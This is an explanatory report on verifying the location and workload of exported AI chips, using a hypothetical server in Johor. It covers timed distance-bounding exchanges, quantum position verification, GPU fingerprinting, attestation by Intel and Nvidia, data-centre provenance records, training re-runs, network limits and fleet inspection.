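On the internet, each message travels in a packet far bigger than one bit, and queues in routers cause delays much longer than the GPU's calculation. With twenty separate rounds, a delay in any one of them could raise the distance limit, because the slowest round sets it. The landmark can instead send all the bits in one packet, and the GPU can combine them with its secret bits in one reply. An extra 10 microseconds of work adds only 1.5 km to the limit, which is acceptable because the official doesn't need precision in metres. With 64 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 18 billion billion.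 If congestion delays the packet, the landmark can try again with a new commitment and new bits.

A relay to Shenzhen would still take at least 17.3 ms, so this version keeps the protection that matters to the official. But it is no more precise than any other round-trip measurement over the internet.

### A trusted device plugged into the server

Dhar and colleagues combined both distances in ProximiTEE, a design for SGX, which is a trusted execution environment in Intel processors. Someone plugs a small trusted device, such as a smart USB stick, into the server. The device exchanges timed messages with the protected program over the cable, and a remote verifier trusts the device's report. Relaying the messages to another machine would add a delay that the device could detect.

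In Johor, the official could then check two short links instead of one long one. A landmark in Singapore would measure the distance to the plug-in device using the device's key, and the device would check that the server's processor was at the other end of its cable. If the holder shipped only the server to Shenzhen, the device's check would fail, and if they shipped both, the landmark's check would fail.

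De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that the method requires a trusted device to stay intact in an untrusted place. This is a serious objection here because the holder could take the device to a laboratory. A plug-in device is easier to protect than a whole server, and the official could replace it if attackers found a weakness. But somebody would have to supply, install and inspect one for every server. SGX also runs on the server's main processor, so even a perfect result would locate that processor, not the GPUs.

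*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) distinguishes "existence checking", which shows that a genuine trusted component exists somewhere, from "residence checking", which shows that it is in a specific device. Some residence checks need a person. In one proposed by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, a user presses the same finger on the verifier's sensor and on a sensor wired to the device's trusted component. Only that fingerprint unlocks the challenge, so a distant accomplice can't answer it. An inspector visiting Johor couldn't use this method because servers don't have fingerprint readers.

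Keys alone can also show that two programs are running on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs each derive a key from the machine they are running on. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If a relay has sent the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This check needs no clock, but it doesn't show where the machine is, since the two keys would also match on a machine in Shenzhen.

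### Timing without a secret

All of these methods depend on a secret key. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) examines whether position could replace the key as the only credential, as when a customer trusts a bank teller because the teller is behind the counter. The paper proves that this is impossible under ordinary assumptions.

A simple example of their result has two landmarks, A and B, on a straight line with the claimed site between them, 300 km from each. At the same instant, A sends a number x and B sends a number y. Both reach the site 1 ms later. A device there calculates an answer that depends on both and sends it to both landmarks, which receive it 2 ms after sending their numbers.

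Now suppose the site is empty, but two helpers are on the line between A and B, one on each side of the site and 100 km from it. The helper nearer A receives x after 0.67 ms, keeps a copy and lets the signal continue. The number y travels 400 km to the same helper and arrives after 1.33 ms. The helper calculates the answer and sends it 200 km back to A, where it arrives after exactly 2 ms. The other helper does the same for B, so each landmark gets the right answer at the right moment even though nobody is at the site.

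A more complicated calculation would not help, because the helpers have the same numbers as an honest device would and can do the same calculation. Chandran and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind can avoid the problem, however many landmarks it uses. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The messages are classical, meaning ordinary data that anyone can copy.
- The honest device has no secret that the helpers lack.
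- The dishonest parties can be in several places and cooperate at the speed of light. In the version that ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* describes, they control all the space that honest parties don't occupy.
- They can store and pass on everything they receive.

Chandran and colleagues avoided their own theorem's conclusion by changing the last assumption. In their "bounded retrieval" model, the landmarks send so much random data that a helper can keep or forward only part of it, which makes secure positioning possible. This would be hard to arrange for a data centre, where storage is plentiful.

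Despite the theorem, a round-trip time still limits how far away the replying machine can be. Each helper in the example was within 300 km of the landmark it answered. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that helpers must be inside an ellipsoid around two landmarks to fool them both. A smuggler with computers only in Shenzhen would be outside any such region around Singapore.

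The theorem does not apply when the device holds a key that cannot leave the chip, because the second assumption no longer holds. In the example, each helper needed only x and y to calculate the answer. If the answer also depends on a secret inside the GPU, a helper has to ask the GPU for the answer, which adds to the round-trip time. The secret has to affect the timed answer, as it does in Brands and Chaum's protocol through the committed bits and the signature on them. If the key only signs a separate message, the helpers can still answer the timed challenge without the GPU.

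The argument fails if someone copies the key. A helper with a copy can calculate every answer locally, and the landmarks are then back in the setting where Chandran and colleagues proved secure location verification impossible. Kavuri and colleagues make this point about all systems that rely on shared keys and trusted hardware, and it is one reason for the interest in quantum methods.

### Quantum position verification

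Quantum position verification replaces part of the challenge with a quantum bit, or qubit, which nobody can copy. A single photon can carry the qubit in its polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. To read the bit, the prover has to measure the photon in the right basis, roughly the right orientation of the detector. Measuring in the wrong basis gives a random result and destroys the original information.

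In a simple version, A sends the photon and the number x, B sends the number y, and the correct measurement basis depends on both numbers. The helper nearer A receives the photon before y, so it would have to guess the basis to measure the photon immediately. If it passes the photon to the other helper instead, it has nothing left to measure, because keeping a copy is physically impossible. The strategy that defeated the classical protocol therefore no longer works.

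The helpers have a stronger strategy if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked however far apart the particles are. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that helpers with an unlimited supply of these particles can defeat any position-verification scheme, including quantum ones. They also proved that secure schemes exist if the helpers share no entanglement. Later work has concentrated on increasing the resources the attack requires. In some recent protocols, the honest prover handles one qubit however long x and y are, while the number of entangled pairs the attackers need grows with that length.

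Three experiments reported in 2026 put these ideas into practice.

| Experiment | Set-up | Result | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Two verifiers 195 m apart, no trust in the quantum equipment | Region 4.5 times smaller in volume than a classical protocol with the same delays could secure | Attackers share very little entanglement |
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Two verifiers 2 km apart | Position to within 75 m | Needs hollow-core optical fibre, which is costly and rare |
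| Kon and colleagues | Prover about 60 m away, commercially available parts | Position certified from 22 minutes of data | Attackers repeat the same strategy every round and have limited computing access |

In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) used weak laser pulses, which are easier to make than single photons. They needed hollow-core fibre because light travels through it at nearly its vacuum speed, and any delay enlarges the region where the prover could be. The prover took under 118 nanoseconds to look up the right basis for each 40-bit challenge in a table.

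The latest of the three, *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 22 September 2026), deals with photons that get lost on the way. The prover creates pairs of entangled photons, keeps one of each pair and sends the other to a verifier. If the verifier's photon is lost in the fibre, the verifier can discard that round without making cheating easier. The team, from JPMorganChase and the quantum-network company Qunnect, completed 260,000 valid rounds with an error rate of about 1.2%. They expect better equipment to cut the time from 22 minutes to less than a second.

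Their chosen settings give a cheat of the kind they considered up to a 1% chance of passing. Kavuri and colleagues set the corresponding figure at 1 in 2⁶⁴ and ran 335 tests of two or four minutes each. The two results are not directly comparable because the assumed attackers have different abilities, but a 1% chance would be uncomfortable for an official checking thousands of servers.

Kon and colleagues list export controls among the rules that could use a certified location. For AI chips, though, passing quantum position verification shows only that somebody operated quantum equipment at the claimed place, while the official needs to know where the GPU is. Physics prevents equipment elsewhere from passing as equipment in Johor, but the owner of the Johor data centre has legitimate access to the site and could install the equipment there and keep it running after shipping the GPUs to Shenzhen.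 The official would still need something to tie the equipment to the GPU.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model. A hardware fingerprint is a measurement of those differences that identifies an individual chip. Two proposals from 2026 use fingerprints instead of keys in location checks.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, address the risk that an attacker with laboratory equipment, such as a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, might extract a GPU's key and copy it. Copying the physical differences across a whole chip should be harder, so their scheme measures these in each chip before sale and stores the results. Later, a server has the chip repeat a measurement, compares the result with the stored one, and uses the response time to calculate the chip's maximum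 distance from the server.

A GPU contains more than a hundred processing units called streaming multiprocessors, and the program has them all increment a shared counter at about the same time. Each unit records the counter value it reads, which shows its place in the order. The order depends partly on tiny differences in the hardware. Repeating this many times produces a long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint.

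If the list were the same every time, a holder could record it once and replay it from Johor. So the server also sends a seed, a number that sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed gives a different fingerprint, and the server uses each seed only once. The manufacturer therefore has to record an answer for every future check before the chip leaves the factory. One check a day for five years would need 1,826 seeds. With eight recordings per seed, as in the experiment, measuring each chip would take almost 12 hours.

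Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and two as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of single checks (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every GPU correctly (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

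These are good results for a first attempt, but the task was to pick the right GPU out of 24. An unregistered GPU would also have a closest match, so enforcement needs a second test of whether the match is close enough. Tee and Happel found a clear gap between most same-chip and different-chip comparisons, although runs on the same GPU occasionally varied a lot. They list larger trials as future work, along with tests of whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. A server would go through all three if it were diverted, but also during its first month of legitimate use.

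The bigger difficulty is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to a point 435,000 km away, further than the Moon, and back. The official would have to subtract nearly all of that time, and so would need to know the shortest possible running time to within a few milliseconds. A holder who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, more than the 26 ms that a fibre round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed). Until someone finds a much faster fingerprint or proves a firm minimum running time, their method can identify a GPU but can't show that it is in Johor.

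### Whether a fingerprint stops a relay

The second proposal, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, is for a customer who rents a GPU and can run programs on it but can't see its serial number or attestation reports. Their program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to reach different parts of the memory and uses the pattern of delays as the fingerprint.

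The pattern was steady. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the delay for a typical multiprocessor varied by about 0.09 clock cycles, and all 358 maps matched the first almost perfectly. But the test of whether fingerprints distinguish chips compared only the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different models with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. A classifier assigned measurements from every multiprocessor to the right chip with 100% accuracy, but a verifier could have told the two chips apart by counting multiprocessors. A smuggler would swap one B200 for another, and for that case Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

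The tests of hardware class, run on three more chips, give stronger evidence. A V100 behaved as a single block of memory, an H200 as two halves, and a B200 as two joined pieces of silicon with an extra delay of 30 cycles between them. A holder who replaced a B200 with a cheaper, older chip would have trouble imitating the B200's behavior.

To estimate location, they combined the fingerprint with round-trip times. The times placed the B200 within 44 km of its declared site and the V100 within 270 km, but located a third host, in Sofia, only to the scale of a continent. The B200 result depended on one landmark with a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which means the device was at most 79 km from that landmark at the speed of light in fibre.

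Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that timing alone is open to relays, but claim that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a nearby proxy could answer in time but couldn't reproduce the registered chip's fingerprint. This would be right if the timed answer contained the fingerprint, but in their experiments it did not. The B200 host ignored pings, so they timed a connection to an open network port and ran the GPU program separately. The GPU takes no part in answering a ping or a connection request.

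Both results then went into one certificate, which uses digests to show whether anyone has altered the records. The digests link the two records but don't prove that the same machine produced both. Suppose a decoy in Johor has the open port and forwards everything else to the GPU in Shenzhen. The landmarks time the decoy, the GPU produces its own correct fingerprint, and the certificate passes every check. The claim fails the exchange test because someone can replace the machine that answers the timed message without changing the fingerprint.

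Putting the fingerprint inside the timed exchange would close the gap in principle, but it has the same problem as Tee and Happel's method, since a full sweep of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds. The fingerprint also has no seed, so a holder who controlled the machine could record the pattern and send it again. Alpay and Alpay describe a setting in which the customer runs the measurement, which makes a replay harder, and they limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts. The method may help a customer check whether a provider has quietly substituted another GPU, but an export official facing a dishonest holder can't rely on it.

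Adding a fingerprint to the key would not protect against a copied key either, if the fingerprint stayed outside the timed exchange. A decoy in Johor with the copied key could give the fast answers itself and relay the slow fingerprint request to the real GPU. For now, the official's best option is a short keyed exchange that the GPU runs itself, assuming that extracting its key costs more than the GPU is worth to a smuggler.

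## Tying the workload and data to the device and its location

Suppose the eight licensed GPUs have signed a fresh nonce, their own timed replies place them near Singapore, and the server really is in its rack in Johor. The server could still be training a model for a company in Shenzhen. The company could log in over the internet, send a program and data, and download the finished model without any chip crossing a border. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers some such arrangements.

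A GPU can't identify the customer because it gets its work from the server's main processor, which accepts work from anyone with an account. Cloud companies can ask customers who owns them and what the work is for, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others. To match a job to a customer, the official needs contracts, payment records and a log of the account behind each job.

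### What a start-up digest leaves out

Attestation covers the software that a device measured as it loaded. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), for example, let a server run a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with memory that the server's owner can't read. The processor measures this machine while creating it, according to *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting the properties of large AI models. TDX also has registers that software can add to afterwards, but a program loaded later appears in them only if the software already running records it. Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's equivalent has no such registers, so its measurements cover only the launch.

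How much a digest reveals depends on how many things the program can do. PyTorch, a common toolkit for AI work, runs whatever script the customer supplies, so its digest reveals nothing about the job. The digest of a program that can only answer queries with one fixed model would reveal far more. But the official would need to have examined the program's code beforehand, and few customers would rent a server that could do nothing else.

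A program's behaviour can also change after loading, for example when an attacker exploits a flaw in it, without changing its start-up digest. Rezabek and colleagues' system doesn't monitor the machine continuously, but they found the checks quick enough to repeat often. Repeated checks would catch altered firmware or an altered hypervisor, but not a forbidden job running on an approved general-purpose program.

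### Intel's combined report on a processor and its GPUs

An AI job runs partly on the main processor and partly on the GPUs, so the official needs to know which GPUs the measured software is using. Intel (2026) recommends a "composite" report for this in its guide to GPU attestation. A client program collects a signed report from the virtual machine and separate evidence from the GPU driver. Intel's service checks the virtual machine's report and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, which returns a signed verdict. Intel's service then combines both sets of findings in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, as many as the Johor server has.

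A signed token does not necessarily mean that the device passed. For example, Intel's sample token, which is valid for five minutes, lists the main processor's security updates as out of date.

The sample token also contains no claim that the GPUs and the main processor are in the same machine. Intel's guide states that the GPU's server can be "local or remote". A holder could run the virtual machine in Johor, collect the GPU evidence from a driver in Shenzhen, and get one valid token for both. Putting the same nonce in both reports wouldn't expose this, because the holder can forward the nonce to both places.

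The encrypted channel that the virtual machine and the GPU set up provides a better link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 paper, explains that the GPU releases the keys for this channel only after the chain of attestations is verified. The server then encrypts data on its way to the GPU and between GPUs. If the official knows from the digest that the virtual machine sends work only over such a channel, and only to GPUs that it has itself checked, then the software and the GPUs are linked.

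This link depends on keys and does not limit distance. A holder could in principle relay the encrypted messages to Shenzhen, but every exchange would then take at least 17 ms. That would make normal AI work impractically slow, though a holder who only wanted to pass a check might accept the delay. The link also depends on the main processor, which is the "trust anchor" in *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers. The keys that researchers extracted in 2025 came from processors of this kind.

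The GPU's own key is more closely tied to its chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes a permanent identity key fused into each GPU. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports. A firmware update can therefore change the signing key, so the official's list should contain each GPU's permanent identity.

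In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of Nvidia's protected mode. This is out of date for a single server, as Intel's eight-GPU reports and the encrypted links on Blackwell show. However, a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs across many servers, and a verifier would have to link all of their reports.

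### Tying a protected machine to a known data centre

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to show a customer that a protected virtual machine is running in a reputable company's data centre. It combines Intel's attestation with a TPM, the separate security chip, which the data-centre company certifies. In the version for a server rented whole, the check works like this:

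1. The company signs a certificate for the physical TPM in the server.
2. When the server starts, it records measurements of the hypervisor and of a "virtual TPM" in the physical one. A virtual TPM is a program that does a TPM's job for a virtual machine.
3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved values.
4. The protected virtual machine puts a digest of the matching public key in its Intel-backed report.
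5. The verifier checks both reports, the nonce in each, the key digest, and a set of software measurements that should appear in both.

The design targets a "mix-and-match" attack, in which an attacker runs the virtual machine on their own hardware and relays the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. If the TPM's response comes from a machine other than the one named in the virtual machine's report, the key digests won't match. If the two machines run different software, the measurements won't match either.

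The attacker could still run identical approved software on both machines. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the shared measurements would then be the same, because measurements describe software and do not identify a machine. The attacker's virtual machine might also accept the remote TPM's key as its own and put the key's digest in its report. To rule this out, the verifier needs either approved software that does not relay requests or a list from the company showing which processor and TPM are in the same server. Intel's report includes a unique processor number that would make such a list possible.

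The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud and formally proved that the design works against an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that Google certifies its TPMs honestly. Those assumptions are reasonable for a Google customer but less so in Johor, where the party under suspicion may run the building. For equipment outside the large clouds, Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could issue the certificates and rely on tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records, which would reintroduce the problems of seals.

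In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use "Proof of Cloud" to mean any evidence that a machine belongs to a known operator's data centre. Some versions are simpler than DCEA and look up the processor's number in a list, such as the one Google publishes for its own servers. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, anyone can take the number from a TDX report and retrieve the server's zone and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also writes the customer's project, zone and machine number into the report, so one customer can't present another's report as its own. Flashbots, the company where several of the DCEA researchers work, has added the lookup to its own verification software, though the lookup works only for Google's servers.

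Intel's version is open to any operator. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a processor with a certain number belongs to a named owner. The statement contains no address. It lasts five years by default in Intel's software, although the draft advises shorter periods. There is no built-in way to revoke a single statement. Resetting the processor gives it a new number and makes old statements useless, but a smuggler has no reason to reset it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre and keep passing the check until the statement expires.

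The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies and projects, maintains a shared database for checking that protected workloads run on legitimate cloud hardware. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes it as a public registry that links processor numbers to verified facilities, with several members signing each entry. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one company to invent an entry, but the signatures don't keep the entry accurate if somebody moves the server. The registry therefore has the same weakness as a written-in location.

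All these checks identify the main processor, not the GPUs. Facility records are therefore most useful to the official as a list of what should be in Johor, to compare with GPU signatures and timed replies.

### Proving that stored data is nearby

A customer with data-residency duties may care more about where a file is than where a chip is. Cryptographers have devised "proofs of possession", which let a customer confirm that a storage company still has a file without downloading all of it. In a simple version, the customer splits the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short authentication code for each. The company stores the blocks and codes. Later the customer asks for a few randomly chosen blocks and checks them against their codes.

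Gondree and Peterson (2013) combined these proofs with timing. Landmarks at known locations request blocks of the data and measure how long the correct blocks take to arrive, so a fast response must come from a copy of the data near the landmark.

Choosing the blocks at random stops a company from keeping only part of the file nearby. If a decoy in Johor has 90% of the blocks and the rest are in Shenzhen, the probability that it can answer a request for 20 random blocks in time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For 50 blocks, the probability is about 0.5%. Slower storage makes the distance limit less precise. A hard disk may take 10 ms to find a block, which adds 1,500 km to the limit if the verifier doesn't subtract that time. A solid-state drive that takes 0.1 ms adds 15 km.

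The proof shows that a complete copy is near the landmark, but it can't rule out a second copy in another country. It also doesn't identify the machine, because any machine with the blocks and codes can answer. An official could use it to confirm that the files of a licensed AI model are near Singapore, but the GPUs in Johor might be running a different model. To link the files to the running model, the protected virtual machine would have to include in its report a digest of the model it loaded.

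### Re-running part of a training job

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Shavit (2023) to use this to check a developer's account of a training run. Firmware on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, computes its digest, and stores the digest or sends it to the verifier. Inspectors later collect the digests from a sample of chips. The developer supplies a transcript of the run, and the verifier repeats some of the segments between snapshots. Training from one snapshot with the stated data and settings should produce the next.

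The verifier can repeat a random sample of segments instead of the whole run. If one segment in ten is false, a sample of 30 will miss all the false ones only about 4% of the time. When comparing results, however, the verifier has to allow for small rounding differences between chips, and a cheat could try to hide changes within that tolerance. A correct result also doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so the GPU has to sign the digests itself.

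Unreported work is harder to find than misreported work, because a developer could describe one job accurately and omit another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting", in which the developer must account for enough of its chips' time that too little remains for a violation. The eight GPUs in Johor provide 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the official can verify jobs that used 5,000 of them, 760 remain unexplained. That is far too little to train a leading model, but it could be enough to adapt an existing one or to contribute to a training run spread over many sites.

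Re-running also requires the developer's data, code and weights, which may be its most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit judged them too inefficient at this scale. He proposed instead that both sides use a computing cluster they both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calls such infrastructure "a tall order", and a company in Johor would have good reason to fear leaks from it. *Hardware-Level Governance* said in 2026 that the method still needs research and development. Shavit left designing an efficient protocol with a security proof to future work.

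### Watching or limiting the network

Another approach is to infer the type of job from outside the chips. Cloud companies already record how much power and network capacity their customers use. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that classifiers trained on such data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It describes the method as usable now where the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their jobs. They could, for example, add pointless traffic or pause the training at intervals to imitate another pattern.

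Limiting traffic would be harder to evade than classifying it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but it would be too slow for the "gradients", the corrections that chips exchange when they train a model together.

If the 128 chips produce 100,000 pieces of text a second at 4 bytes each, their output is 0.4 megabytes a second. The gradients for a model with 10 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, total 20 gigabytes. Sending them once over a link limited to that rate would take about 14 hours, and ordinary training exchanges gradients many thousands of times.

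Newer training methods exchange them much less often. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A limit of 0.4 megabytes a second is far below those speeds, but each improvement in these methods would require a lower limit, which would eventually interfere with legitimate work. The limit also has no effect on work that fits within the 128 chips.

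The main advantage is confidentiality, because the inspector doesn't need to see code or data. But someone has to guard the equipment and look for hidden cables. The researchers who proposed the 128-chip example think existing technology would need only minor changes. *Hardware-Level Governance* is more cautious, and rates limits in outside network equipment as a near-term possibility and limits built into the chips as speculative. For the Johor server, a limit could stop the eight GPUs from joining a larger training run, but not from answering questions for a forbidden customer.

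### A guarantee processor in a tamper-reacting enclosure

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), whose designers also proposed the private location check, would put a second processor next to the AI chip to monitor the instructions and data going to and from it. This "guarantee processor" could count the chip's calculations, compare the contents of its memory with a declared job, or block connections to other chips. The chip and the guarantee processor would sit inside an enclosure that detects intrusion and then wipes the secret keys or blows tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

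FlexHEG could check hidden work without revealing secrets, because its guarantee processor has access to everything but needs to report only a result, such as "this chip stayed below the limit". Both sides would have to trust the processor, so the designers recommend open-source components that anyone can inspect. A company might still suspect that whoever wrote the rules had left a way to read its data.

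Physical security is a more serious obstacle. The holder would have the enclosure for years and could practise on other enclosures, much as Johnston's team did with seals. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early ones may be less secure and that reaching a high standard could take several years. A sensitive enclosure could also destroy an honest owner's expensive chip in a false alarm. And all the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, which would slow it down. *Hardware-Level Governance* found no published research that had worked out by how much.

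*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, whose text dates from November 2024, estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance* still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development. It would be cheaper to use the counters already in Nvidia's H100, which track its calculations and data traffic. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so their readings are poor evidence if the chip's holder can tamper with the firmware.

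### One signed record for the Johor server

The official could combine these checks as follows, assuming GPUs that can run a short timed exchange themselves:

1. **Seal record.** Before the server starts work, an inspector records the permanent identities of the eight GPUs and the main processor, seals the GPUs inside the case, and fixes the case to the building. The inspector signs this record, S.
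2. **Nonce.** For each check, the official sends a fresh nonce, N. Each GPU commits to its secret bits.
3. **Timed exchange.** A landmark in Singapore sends each GPU a random challenge and times the reply, which must arrive within 10 ms. The challenges and replies, together with the commitments, form a transcript, T.
4. **Workload digest.** The protected virtual machine supplies W, a digest of its log of jobs.
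5. **Device signatures.** Each GPU signs h = H(N, S, T, W, V), where H produces a digest and V is the virtual machine's public key. The virtual machine puts h in its own report, where TDX provides a 64-byte field for such data.
6. **Final record.** The landmark adds the measured times to the signatures and reports, and signs the whole record.

If the holder later replaces the workload log or attaches the signatures to another day's transcript, h will no longer match. But h doesn't show that the log's entries are true, because a GPU will sign a digest without checking the log behind it. The replies place the GPUs near Singapore only because each GPU calculates its own reply. Likewise, S identifies the inspection the check relies on but doesn't show whether the seal is still intact. An electronic seal with its own key could also sign N, which would give the official current evidence about the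 seal.

The log can show the order of jobs without revealing what they were. If the entry for job k is jₖ, the virtual machine calculates Wₖ = H(Wₖ₋₁, jₖ). Each W depends on all earlier entries, so the holder can't delete a job once the official has received a later W. Each entry contains the customer's account, digests of the program and model, the GPUs used, the start and finish times, and a random number that prevents anyone from guessing a customer's name and testing the guess against the digest. The entries stay in Johor unless an auditor has grounds to ask for them.

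| Pair | Check that binds the two | Exchange still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and object | A tag that breaks on removal, compared with a record from the day it went on | Parts elsewhere in the server that the tag doesn't touch |
| Key and chip | A secret fused into the GPU, Nvidia's certificate, and a list of the GPUs sold | A computer with a copied key in place of the GPU |
| Chip and place | A timed exchange that uses the GPU's own secret bits | Another site within the distance limit, such as Kuala Lumpur |
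| Chip and host | An encrypted channel to each GPU from approved software, with a limit on reply time | A computer with a copied processor key in place of the host |
| Chip and workload | Approved software that logs every job, with the GPU's signature on the log's digest | A forbidden job run under other software between checks |

The exchange in the last row is the easiest to make. The holder could shut down the approved virtual machine, run the GPUs under ordinary software for a week, and then restart the virtual machine. The log would be accurate but have a gap, which the holder could explain as a repair or a quiet week. A signed count of the GPU's calculations would show that it had been in use, if the holder couldn't reset the count. Until GPUs have such a counter, the official can compare the gaps with the data centre's power records, although a dishonest operator could alter those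 too.

With existing chips, the third step also has to change, because most AI accelerators can't run the timed exchange. The protected virtual machine could run the exchange with the landmark instead, and separately time a short message to each GPU over their encrypted channel. A GPU that answered within 0.2 ms would be at most 30 km from the main processor. This works like ProximiTEE, with the virtual machine in place of the plug-in device. Engineers would have to test how quickly a GPU can answer and make sure the holder couldn't slow the virtual machine's clock.

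A copied processor key would defeat this interim version. With that key, a cheap computer in Johor could answer the landmark, invent the GPUs' reply times and sign a false log, while the real GPUs in Shenzhen signed whatever digest it sent them. The interim version is therefore suitable only against a holder who lies about the server but cannot extract keys from its main processor.

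## Checking a large fleet: inspection, sampling and missing replies

An official can spend weeks on one server in Johor, but not on every server abroad. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's location tool covers 100,000 GPUs, enough to fill 12,500 servers like the one in Johor. With a fleet that size, the verifier has to check most chips cheaply and automatically, and visit only the few that look wrong.

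Avellar and Grunewald describe how the United States could combine methods that would take about a year to introduce. Timing checks would run continuously, occasional video inspections would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and follow up unexplained results. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported that Nvidia would also combine methods, sending inspectors and requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its tool.

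### From sale to inspection

Checking a fleet starts with a register that lists each GPU's permanent identity, its owner and the site where its licence allows it to be. BIS has no such register. Its licence applications and export filings show the total a company has received over the years, not what is in the building today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald cite one exception as a model. Data centres with "validated end user" status had to keep logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule then removed that status, according to Holland & Knight.

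A register goes out of date the first time someone resells a chip without telling BIS. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Both plans need help from foreign resellers and governments, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would provide it.

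When the holder installs a GPU, the verifier should have the GPU sign a nonce, match its identity to the register and record its first reply times. An inspector can seal the server on the same visit. Landmarks can then time the GPU's replies regularly, perhaps once a day. If a reply is too slow or never comes, the verifier looks for an ordinary explanation and sends an inspector only if it finds none.

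BIS could do this work itself, leave it to exporters, or accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties. Exporters have sales records and technical access, but they earn money from the customers they would be checking. To avoid that conflict of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks.

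### Five ways to check a location

The table compares the five main methods. The ratings for access and effectiveness come from Avellar and Grunewald, who describe them as their own judgement, not the result of tests.

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Skilled staff and travel | Invasive | High | Staged equipment, especially with notice |
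| Remote video from fixed cameras | Installing and protecting cameras | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Medium | A false or synthetic feed |
| Guided video walkthrough | Staff time at both ends | Relatively invasive | Medium | A convincing set in another building |
| Short-notice return of selected chips | Shipping, secure storage, trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | A chip brought back in time, or a substitute |
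| Timing of replies | Firmware and landmarks | Not invasive | High | Relays, and chips that are switched off |

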